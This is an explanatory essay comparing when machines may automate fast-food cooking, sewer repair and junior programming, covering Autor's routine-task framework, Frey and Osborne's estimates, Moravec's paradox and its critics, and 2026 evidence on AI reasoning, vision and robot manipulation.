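# Burger flipping or knowledge work: which is automated first?

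## What it means for a job to be automated first

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise be paid to do. For most of economic history, it meant machines taking over physical labour. Well into the 2010s, many people expected computers and robots to continue this pattern, replacing low-wage physical workers such as fast-food cooks first and office workers and professionals later, if at all. Whether that order is right depends partly on how hard each kind of work is for a machine, and partly on practical factors such as the machine's price relative to the wage and how long it takes to install.

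A fast-food cook fries chips, turns burgers, puts orders together and cleans the grill. A sewer repairer works out where a pipe is blocked or cracked, gets to it and fixes it. A junior programmer writes and corrects code that a senior colleague has asked for. People disagree about which of these workers a machine will replace first, and much of the disagreement comes from using "replace" and "first" to mean different things.

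### Tasks, jobs and workplaces

A task is one piece of work, such as frying a basket of chips. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A machine can take over some of those tasks without eliminating the job. The job disappears only if machines cover the whole bundle or the employer divides the remaining tasks among fewer people. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the example of the cash machine, which took over many of a bank teller's functions although it could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. A machine can therefore take over a task without copying everything the person did.

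Researchers who compare hundreds of occupations usually use O*NET, the US government database that lists the tasks and abilities of each occupation. Many of its ratings come with examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high. Researchers can use these entries to calculate an exposure score, which measures how much a technology's abilities overlap with an occupation's tasks. There are newer scores for language models. An exposure score does not forecast job loss, because it leaves out the price of the machine and whether the employer would use it to cut staff or to get more done with the same staff.

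How easily a job can be automated also depends on the workplace. In a structured environment, somebody has arranged objects and events to be predictable. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's 1960 remark that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known attempt to estimate which jobs computers could take, gives the example of Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could find their way. A fast-food kitchen, with its fixed fryer and identical patties, is already partly structured in the way a factory is. A broken sewer is unstructured, because nobody has prepared it for a robot. A programmer's work happens entirely on a computer, so it requires no seeing or gripping, although the instructions may be vague.

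### Four senses of "first"

"A machine replaces the cook first" can be a claim about capability, cost, deployment or employment. It is true of capability if a machine can do the cook's tasks, to the standard the job needs, before any machine can do the programmer's. It is true of cost if using a machine becomes cheaper than paying the cook before it becomes cheaper than paying the programmer. It is true of deployment if machines do the cook's tasks in paid work, not just in demonstrations or trials, before they do the programmer's. It is true of employment if machines reduce the number of working cooks before they reduce the number of working programmers.

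Two forecasters could disagree about which job was automated first and both be right, if one measures capability and the other measures cost, deployment or employment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot arm can run a fryer in the laboratory in year 1, and a program can write a junior programmer's code in year 4. The cook is first on capability. But the arm costs more than the wages it saves until year 8, and the restaurant chain needs until year 12 to refit its kitchens, whereas the program costs a few dollars a day and is on every desk by year 5. The programmer is therefore first on cost and deployment. Now suppose that the software firm wins enough new business by writing code cheaply to keep all its programmers, while the chain sells no more chips than before and drops one cook from each shift. The cook is then first on employment.

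Most people care about automation in the sense of employment, but this is the hardest sense to interpret because the number of cooks also changes with wages, recessions and how often people eat out. Capability is the easiest to argue about without gathering data, which may be why the older forecasts mostly address it.

### Routine work

Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic is non-routine, even though a taxi driver would call it routine, because in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for it. Reading the scrawl on a handwritten cheque is also non-routine. Both non-routine examples illustrate Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to program computers to do adult reasoning tasks than to match a small child's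 perception and movement.

Crossing that distinction with the one between physical work and information work gave four cells, and a prediction for each.

| Kind of task | Examples from 2003 | Predicted effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Substantial substitution |
| Routine manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Substantial substitution |
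| Non-routine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others | Strong complementarities |
| Non-routine manual | Janitorial services, truck driving | Limited opportunities for either |

"Complementarities" here means that the computer makes the worker more valuable. A lawyer with a fast way to search old cases writes better briefs, so the lawyer's own hours are worth more. The formal version is a short equation for output:

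Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

L_R is the routine work that people do, C is computer capital, L_N is the non-routine work that people do, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Routine labour and computer capital are added together inside the bracket, so a unit of either does the same work, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket, so when computing gets cheaper and the bracket grows, each hour of non-routine work produces more. The routine wage falls, some workers move to non-routine tasks, and computers do the routine work they leave. The equation mainly covers three of the four cells. Autor and colleagues set aside non-routine manual work, such as a janitor's, because they expected computers to have little effect on it.

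They then tested the idea on US data by matching government ratings of what each occupation involves with census and survey records of who worked in it. On a scale of percentiles of the 1960 workforce, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998, and routine manual work fell by 4.3. Non-routine analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and non-routine interactive work (managing and dealing with people) rose by 11.5. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Because the data track the work people held, they are evidence about employment as well as capability, though they concern the computers of the last century.

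The cook's frying looks like routine manual work, and the cook's cleaning looks like the janitor's work. The sewer repairer's work is non-routine manual, and most of the programmer's is non-routine cognitive. So parts of the cook's job should be automated before the programmer's, and so should the bookkeeper's job, even though it is office work. This scheme divides work by whether somebody can write rules for it, not by how much it pays. Clerks and assembly workers, who were most at risk, mostly earned middle incomes. Economists later described a hollowing-out of middle-income jobs, with growth in low- and high-income jobs. Frey and Osborne cite one such finding, that the share of US working hours in service occupations grew by 30 percent between 1980 and 2005.

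### Polanyi's paradox

The rules for cleaning a room are hard to write down because people know how to do it without being able to explain fully how they do it. Autor and colleagues took this explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Such know-how is called tacit knowledge. A skilled driver, for example, cannot put into words everything that goes into driving.

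In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), David Autor returned to the point that engineers cannot program a computer to follow a procedure nobody can state, which he called Polanyi's paradox. He used it to explain why jobs at both ends of the labour market had survived computerisation. Cleaners rely on tacit skill in seeing and handling things, managers rely on tacit skill in judging and persuading people, and neither could state that skill as a set of rules. Autor saw two ways around the obstacle. Engineers can control the environment so that the tacit skill is no longer necessary, as with the stickers on the warehouse floor, or they can use machine learning, in which a program learns the pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. He still thought the obstacles to automating work that needs flexibility, judgement and common sense were immense.

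Polanyi's point is a strong argument against hand-written rules but a much weaker one against machine learning, which needs examples of the skill and a way to score attempts, not a description of it. The practical question is then which kinds of work have plenty of examples.

### How Frey and Osborne made their estimates

Frey and Osborne had taken the same approach a year earlier. They observed that by 2013 engineers understood city driving and handwriting well enough to largely automate both, although ten years before, the two had been examples of what computers could not do. They argued that with enough data a computer could now do almost any task, unless the task involved one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects by physical contact), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

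"The Future of Employment" quantifies which jobs can be automated, using 702 occupations from O*NET. Frey and Osborne, together with a group of machine-learning researchers, went through the task lists of the 70 occupations they felt most sure about and marked each occupation 1 or 0 by hand. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do every task in the job.

Next they picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represented social intelligence. Each occupation was then described by a list of nine numbers, x.

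A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, then filled in the rest. It gives every occupation a hidden score f(x) and converts the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A score of zero means a probability of 50 percent, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The scores come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes occupations with similar numbers have similar scores. An occupation gets a high probability if its nine numbers resemble those of several jobs marked 1, and a probability closer to 50 percent if they don't resemble those of any job in the labelled set.

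Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it sort the other half, over a hundred random splits. Its average score on a standard measure was 0.894, which means that, given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, it ranked the one marked 1 higher about 89 times in 100. The score measures agreement with the researchers' own labels rather than accuracy in predicting automation, since nobody had a list of occupations that computers had actually taken over. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that the true answer for any job would be known only afterwards.

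The main finding was that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 0.7, over "perhaps a decade or two". Here are some of the entries behind that figure.

| Occupation | Probability | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food cooks | 81% | 1 |
| Septic tank servicers and sewer pipe cleaners | 83% | none |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 35% | 0 |
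| Computer programmers | 48% | none |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | 1 |

The cook's rank is clear enough, but the sewer repairer's depends on whether the job counts as pipe cleaning or plumbing, which are ranked very far apart. Some of that gap must come from the method. Plumbers had a hand label of 0 and sewer cleaners had no label, so the sewer cleaners' figure rests entirely on nine numbers. Only the one for cramped spaces was meant to measure unstructured work, and none records whether the worker knows what is in the pipe.

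The junior programmer's position is just as unclear. Programmers got 48 percent, but application software developers, who do much of the same work, got 4.2 percent. In the same paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that even the work of software engineers might soon be largely computerisable.

The classifier's results also sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. Waiters were labelled 0, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of automation, an oddity that the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes. Surveyors were labelled 1 and got 38 percent. Frey and Osborne had allowed for such differences by treating the labels as noisy measurements, which the pattern across all the occupations could correct. But these 70 labels were supposed to be the ones they were surest of. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, also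 argues that keeping only the occupations on which everyone agrees does not remove bias, because a whole room of machine-learning researchers can be wrong in the same direction. That seems right, and it matters most for jobs the researchers had never done.

### Which forecasts put low-wage work first

Of these forecasts, only Frey and Osborne's implied that low-wage work in general would be automated first. Autor and colleagues expected automation to hurt clerks and assembly workers but not janitors, and by Autor's 2014 argument, cleaning is hard to automate for much the same reason as managing. Frey and Osborne saw themselves as breaking with that pattern. In their results, average pay and education both fell as the probability of automation rose, and they wrote that computers would "mainly substitute for low-skill and low-wage jobs in the near future". This tendency had large exceptions,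 including accountants. Childcare workers were also an exception, with a probability of 8.4 percent despite their low pay.

It was also a forecast about capability. Frey and Osborne said they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out much of what determines cost, deployment and employment, including future wages, the price of equipment, labour shortages, regulation and public resistance. They also did not count jobs in which a machine does some of the tasks and the worker does the rest.

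The researchers ranked low-wage workers first even though they thought physical work was hard for machines. They wrote that the main problems of robot perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully resolved within a decade or two. But the hand-skill variables did little to lower a job's rated risk, and high-risk occupations required more manual dexterity on average than low-risk ones (36 against 22 on a scale from 0 to 100). The low-risk jobs required more originality (51 against 32) and persuasion (48 against 32). The fast-food cook ranked ahead of the programmer mostly because the cook's job requires little originality or persuasion, which the researchers expected to be the hardest skills to automate.

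## Moravec's argument and the case against it

Frey and Osborne expected work that requires originality to be harder to automate than work that requires hand skill. Some roboticists had been arguing the opposite since the 1980s. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is the original statement of Moravec's paradox. If it applies to paid work, machines should be able to do a programmer's job before a cook's or a sewer repairer's.

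In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec described how researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only had to reason already performed at roughly the level of first-year university students, but even the best robot-control programs could take hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and many attempts failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a person had to type in the moves, and the only machines robotics could offer for moving the pieces were complex and unreliable.

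### Why an easy skill can be hard to copy

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it. Moravec thought that people are bad at reasoning in absolute terms and had not noticed because they had no competition until computers arrived. People also do not notice how good they are at seeing and walking, since everyone they meet can do the same. They judge a task by the effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

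Arithmetic is the extreme case. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec pointed out that a person doing a long sum uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired as arithmetic circuits would outcompute the early computers a millionfold. The machines of the 1950s seemed brilliant because they were compared with people, who are very bad at arithmetic.

Other AI researchers made similar remarks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, later complained that early researchers had equated intelligence with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems, and had left out tasks like telling a coffee cup from a chair.

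Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, turned the argument into an explicit order. He pictured human abilities as a landscape with water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory are lowlands, which began to flood around 1950. Theorem proving and chess are foothills, and the water was reaching them as he wrote. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, and he expected them to go under within another half century. (Social interaction looks less safe up there now that chatbots hold fluent conversations.)

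His dates fit this order less well. In 1991 he forecast that robots able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients would arrive in roughly 2000 to 2010, and robots with humanlike reasoning only in 2030 to 2040. He thought slow computers were a major obstacle, and that a billion operations per second would be enough for the first generation. By his own account, high-end personal computers were reaching that speed in 2000. No general-purpose robot cook followed, so robots must have lacked something besides processing speed.

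### Erdil's version: skills at which people hardly differ

Age alone cannot fully explain which skills are hard to automate, because some old skills turned out to be easy for machines. Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gave the example of communication in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. Erdil proposed that a skill is hard to copy if it is old and getting better at it greatly improved survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because being good at it is of little use among others who are bad at it.

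He also asked what evolution had optimised. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, whereas the brain's 100 trillion connections, at one byte each, hold about 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain the skills themselves and can contain only a design for a brain that learns them. Erdil put the brain's speed at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 operations over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. Leading AI systems were already trained with more computation than this, and on far more data, so any advantage the brain keeps must come from better methods of learning. Its best methods should be for the skills that were under the strongest selection.

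Researchers can't directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggested measuring how much people differ at it. Strong selection leaves little variation between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People mistake this variation for difficulty, so they rank chess as harder than speaking, and speaking as harder than controlling their muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the opposite. His rule is that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training time, the earlier machines should take over the task. Plentiful training data should also make automation come earlier.

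On this basis he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and large parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. In his scheme, working in person does not protect a job by itself, since teachers and pharmacists work in person but need little dexterity.

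Erdil did not rank cooks, but his rule seems to predict that some of their tasks will be automated later than others. Most people can learn to turn a patty or wipe down a grill about equally well, so those tasks should be automated late. Devising a menu should be automated early, because a few chefs are far better at it than everyone else. The rule also assumes that a machine has to work the way a person does, but a dishwasher cleans plates without being able to hold a sponge.

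One reader of the essay objected that physical skill varies enormously too, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however long they trained. Another replied that covering ground on foot is an old skill in the relevant sense, but gymnastics is not. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old can walk it in about nine, which is 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to a champion. The reply is fair, but running times and chess results have no common unit, so anyone who applies the rule has to judge by feel which gap is wider.

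### Schaal's index

Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics applied the idea to the whole US labour market in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). He had three language models read about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET and score each task 0, 1 or 2 on four properties, with 2 meaning easiest to automate. His instructions to the models included these examples:

| Property | Example of a 0 | Example of a 2 |
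|---|---|---|
| Performance variance (PV): how much trained workers differ | Routine blood draws | Developing trading algorithms |
| Tacit knowledge (TK): how little experience the task needs | Inspecting event venues | Typing paper forms into spreadsheets |
| Data abundance (DA): how many digital examples exist | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| Algorithmic gap (AG): how small the brain's advantage is | Repairing household plumbing | Writing software documentation |

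An occupation's exposure E is then a weighted average over its tasks:

E = Σ w × (PV + TK + DA + AG)/4 ÷ Σ w

The weight w is twice as large for tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation. For example, a task with scores of 2, 0, 2 and 2 contributes 1.5.

Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. Exposure rose with wages, and the scores correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's. The tasks that looked easiest to automate on the other three properties tended to require tacit knowledge gained through experience, which would leave junior professionals more exposed than senior ones.

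As evidence for Moravec's order, though, the index is close to circular. The instructions called for a score of 0 on the algorithmic gap for any task that requires significant physical manipulation, with plumbing as the example, so a low rank for maintenance and construction was partly built in. Schaal concedes that the examples may have raised the scores for software engineering, but doubts that they explain the rest of the ranking. He also points to the correlation of 0.81 between the scores from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but that shows only that the two models interpreted the instructions similarly. Google's smaller model agreed less, and rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians ranked in the top five. The index is useful for showing what Erdil's theory implies for some 900 occupations, but those implications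 would still have to be compared with what machines go on to do.

### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the theory itself is wrong. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argued that nobody had ever tested the claim. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on the sample. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and nobody discusses them because programmers solved them long ago. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and get little attention because there is little progress to report. Researchers discuss the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, such as football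 and web search. Anyone who looks only at these will see a strong negative relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists among tasks in general.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked in closed domains with fixed rules but failed elsewhere, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox also consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the evolutionarily older skills beneath it. The real limit might be feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way.

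His last objection is historical. Computer vision was the standard example of the paradox until around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning sharply improved machines' ability to recognise objects and people stopped citing it. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they needed fast graphics chips to be put to use. Robotics could improve just as sharply, so he thinks expecting slow progress there is false comfort.

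The point about selection is right for tasks in general but weaker for jobs. Hardly anyone earns a living from tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, and employers do not hire people for work that no person can do. That leaves work that people can do and machines cannot yet do well, and the dispute about cooks and programmers is over which part of it machines will manage next. Erdil's argument also does not require a negative correlation, across all tasks, between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. He wrote that the two are weakly correlated at best, and expressly rejected the view that they are unrelated.

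The history of vision is a more serious problem, because it suggests that the hard skills were hard for a reason other than their age. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data, though it accepts the evolutionary account of why people find handling objects easy. The web has plenty of captioned pictures and worked solutions but very little about how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because that knowledge is tacit. The company reported that its model averaged 52 percent success on a set of household challenges after extra training, mostly on less than nine hours of data per task. A comparison model without the earlier training on robot data completed none of them. If the shortage is the main obstacle, physical skills will stay hard to automate only until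 somebody collects enough examples.

### Mathematics and eyesight in 2026

Mathematics is a fair test of Erdil's rule because he put it first on his list in December 2024, before the main results came in. By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. The formalisation is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to the Stanford survey cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Moravec and Erdil predicted this order, and it is strong evidence against treating originality as a lasting bottleneck.

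At least in mathematics, it also makes it hard to keep calling superhuman reasoning a myth, as Narayanan did at the start of the year. It is consistent with his remark about feedback, however. A proof checker can immediately verify whether an argument holds, so he would expect quick progress in mathematics. The two explanations give different predictions for work such as running a company, which is recent in evolutionary terms and which people do with very uneven success, but where results are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. Erdil's rule implies that parts of that work will be automated early, though he expected a lack of data to delay it, whereas the feedback explanation implies that it will be automated late.

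The rest of the evidence from Kelly and colleagues at Google concerns easy questions. They wrote 544, in groups of four close variants, and asked 18 models each question six times. A typical question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times over. Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73 percent of wrong answers, although only 58 percent of the questions included an image. Longer reasoning barely reduced these errors. When the researchers cut one model's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by 3 on vision questions.

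They also came close to plotting Narayanan's graph. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning (76 and 77 percent) and best on vision (84 percent), while the models did best on mathematics (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

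Narayanan could answer that this is his selection problem again. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it and reviewers judged it easy for people, so the whole set comes from one corner of his graph. The negative relation also disappears when questions are compared individually, since those that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that three solved. The filter explains why the models failed, but it doesn't obviously explain why so many of the failures were errors in visual perception.

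Other benchmarks from 2026 found the same weakness with different questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of visual intuition, and traced 53 percent to perception and 5 percent to abstract reasoning. *Artificial Effort* (2026) ran 23 models on tasks that economists use to make volunteers work. Every model added numbers perfectly, but many struggled to count the zeros in a grid. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that all eight models it tested failed the same 62 percent of its counting items.

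However, models have already caught up with people on some judgements about space, as they have on object recognition. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models where things are in a scene and where they would end up after a movement. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 94 percent to people's 87 on questions such as which of two objects is closer, and 86 to their 71 on which objects count as near. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are rough, but they do not suggest that people are better at vision as a whole. All of these tests used pictures, and none required a machine to pick anything up.

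Within a single kind of task, how hard a task is for people is a decent guide to how hard it is for AI. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three models on mazes, sudoku and other puzzles. Within each type, the puzzles harder for people were mostly harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of programs that operate a computer, found that 76 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person over two hours were hard for the programs, compared with 44 percent of those that take under half an hour. Many of the short tasks that were hard for the programs involved perception and quick reactions, such as closing a pop-up window that moves.

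### What is left for predicting the order

Moravec's paradox therefore fails as a general law that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. A programmer's harder assignments will probably be automated later than the simple ones, as common sense suggests. But common sense is unreliable for comparing different kinds of work. Whether a job requires a degree or is mentally exhausting is a very poor guide to whether machines will manage it before they manage a job that almost anyone can learn in a week.

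Under every version of the argument, machines become capable of programming before sewer repair. Code is recent in evolutionary terms, programmers differ widely in ability, the web holds a vast number of examples, and a computer can test code by running it. Pipe repair depends on evolutionarily old skills of hand and eye, and few recordings exist for a machine to learn from. The cook's case is less certain because a restaurant chain can rearrange a kitchen so that the machine needs less skill.

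The explanations differ more on how long the gap will last, though neither predicts a date. Physical work could stay hard for a long time if the obstacle is the brain's methods of learning, but if the obstacle is a lack of data, the gap could close as abruptly as it did for object recognition.

Moravec's argument also leaves out wages, prices and customers' patience, though he knew from experience how much those matter. In 2000 he reported that only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide. Most followed wires buried in factory floors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Newer models steered by bar codes and walls and worked well technically, but most buyers lost interest once they learned that every change of route needed an expensive specialist. Customers also routinely rejected robots that ran without fault for a month and then got stuck in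 a corner or fell down the stairs. He estimated that a robot had to go six months between such mistakes before a customer would tolerate one.

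## Why handling objects is hard for robots, and what they can do now

The mobile robots that Moravec's customers rejected only had to drive around a building without getting stuck. A robot cook also has to pick things up, which gives it many more ways to fail. By December 2026, robots were picking goods reliably in some warehouses and folding towels for laundries, and scores on object-handling tests had risen sharply since the summer. But on real robot arms, the best general-purpose AI model completed only about one in ten of the hardest test tasks.

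### Picking up a burger patty

A cook moves a thawed burger patty from a tray to a grill in a second or two without thinking about it. For a robot arm to do the same, its software has to solve several problems, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the patty.

The software has to calculate from camera images where the patty is in three dimensions, and where one patty ends and the next begins. Steam, glare, grease on the lens or a small error in the figure for the camera's position relative to the arm can shift the answer by a few millimetres. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes an October 2026 test called RoboColiseum, in which four general-purpose AI models controlled simulated robots. All four scored lower when the testers added noise to the images or blocked part of the lens. When the testers withheld depth readings, which give the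 distance to each point in the picture, the success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent.

Next, the software has to choose how to hold the patty. Fingers that close on its edges will fold it, whereas a thin spatula slid underneath will lift it flat. Software can recognise an object and still choose a bad grip. One model in the RoboColiseum test identified a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. It lifted the pot with both hands after the testers told it to hold the handles.

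A robot gripper drops a burger patty if it uses too little force and tears it if it uses too much. The range of workable force is narrower for a soft patty than for a glass bottle, and it changes as the meat thaws. A camera cannot measure force directly and can only show its effects, such as a dent. Still, Physical Intelligence's robots have handled some delicate tasks without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the household challenges that the company attempted said he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but more demonstrations turned out to be enough.

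If the patty starts to slide, the gripper has to tighten almost at once. According to DoNews' *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a Chinese technology column, this takes 20 to 100 corrections a second. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading language model, updates its plan only once or twice a second. In one test, a language model guided a real arm through a game of Chinese checkers, and pieces slipped or ended up out of place 14 times. A slow planner therefore needs a separate, much faster controller for the grip.

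The robot also has to detect when something has gone wrong. Using *RoboDojo*, a set of standard tests for robot arms, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that many control programs failed to line up a card with its slot and then pushed anyway. They ran through a learned sequence without checking whether the previous step had worked. Memory also helps. In the RoboColiseum test, a model put blocks into a box in all four arrangements when it had a record of its earlier moves, but in only two without one. In both failures, the robot picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

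Mistakes also carry over from one stage to the next. If the camera's estimate of the patty's position is a few millimetres out, the gripper closes off-centre, the patty hangs unevenly, and it slips sooner. An observer might blame the gripper for an error that began with the camera's estimate.

### How small errors add up

Making one burger might take 20 steps like this. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps do not affect each other, the chance of completing all n of them is:

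P = p^n

If a robot gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it gets through all 20 steps about 82 percent of the time, so nearly one burger in five goes wrong. The table's last column applies the formula to a hypothetical restaurant that makes 300 burgers a day.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Failed burgers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 192 |
| 99% | 82% | 55 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 6 |

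To make 99 percent of its burgers correctly, the robot would need to succeed at 99.95 percent of steps, which means failing about once in 2,000. A robot that looks nearly perfect at one step can therefore still fail too often to be useful for the whole job.

The formula is only a guide because real steps affect each other. For example, a crooked patty makes it harder to add the cheese. But a robot that detects its mistakes can fix some of them. If it repairs nine out of every ten failed steps, 99 percent reliability per step becomes 99.9 percent.

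Some evidence suggests that recovery helps this much. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes RoboDawn, a system in which a general model trained on images and text gives commands to a robot. After one demonstration, RoboDawn completed 31 percent of RoboDojo's simulated tasks when limited to 60 commands and 47 percent when allowed 240, which gave it time to try again after failing.

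Trying again is less useful at a grill than in folding towels, because a robot can refold a towel but can't fix a burnt patty. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, their survey of robots for the research group Epoch AI, that timing makes many cooking errors impossible to undo.

### The shortage of robot data

Physical Intelligence blamed Moravec's paradox on a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots lack this advantage. Robot developers have to get examples of movement some other way.

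The most direct way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records what it does. For RoboDojo's real-world tests, operators moved one robot arm by hand and an identical arm copied it. Three cameras and the arm's sensors recorded the movement 25 times a second. Four operators together gave 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, which produced 17.9 hours of data, or about 36 seconds per demonstration. The recordings are accurate, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time.

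Simulation is cheaper because software can generate both the scenes and the movements, and many simulated robots can practise at once. Chen and colleagues used it for part of their training data, but they warn that a simulator does not fully capture contact between objects, inaccurate motors or noisy cameras. All three affect how well a robot can grip raw meat.

Video of people doing chores is the most plentiful source of training data. It shows many different kitchens, pans and mistakes, and people can record it without a robot. However, it contains no motor commands or force measurements, and a human hand is a different shape from a gripper, so the model has to infer which robot movements would have the same effect. Until 2026 it was unclear how much robots could learn from such video.

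The best evidence comes from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure's robot succeeded at 9 percent of household tasks in 30 rented homes where it had never trained. After Figure added recordings of people doing chores to the training data, the robot succeeded at 56 percent. The robot, the task data and the model's design stayed the same, so the improvement came from the recordings. This supports the view that robots have lacked data more than some special method that the brain uses. It does not settle the matter, because the robot still failed at 44 percent of the tasks and nobody knows where the gains will level off.

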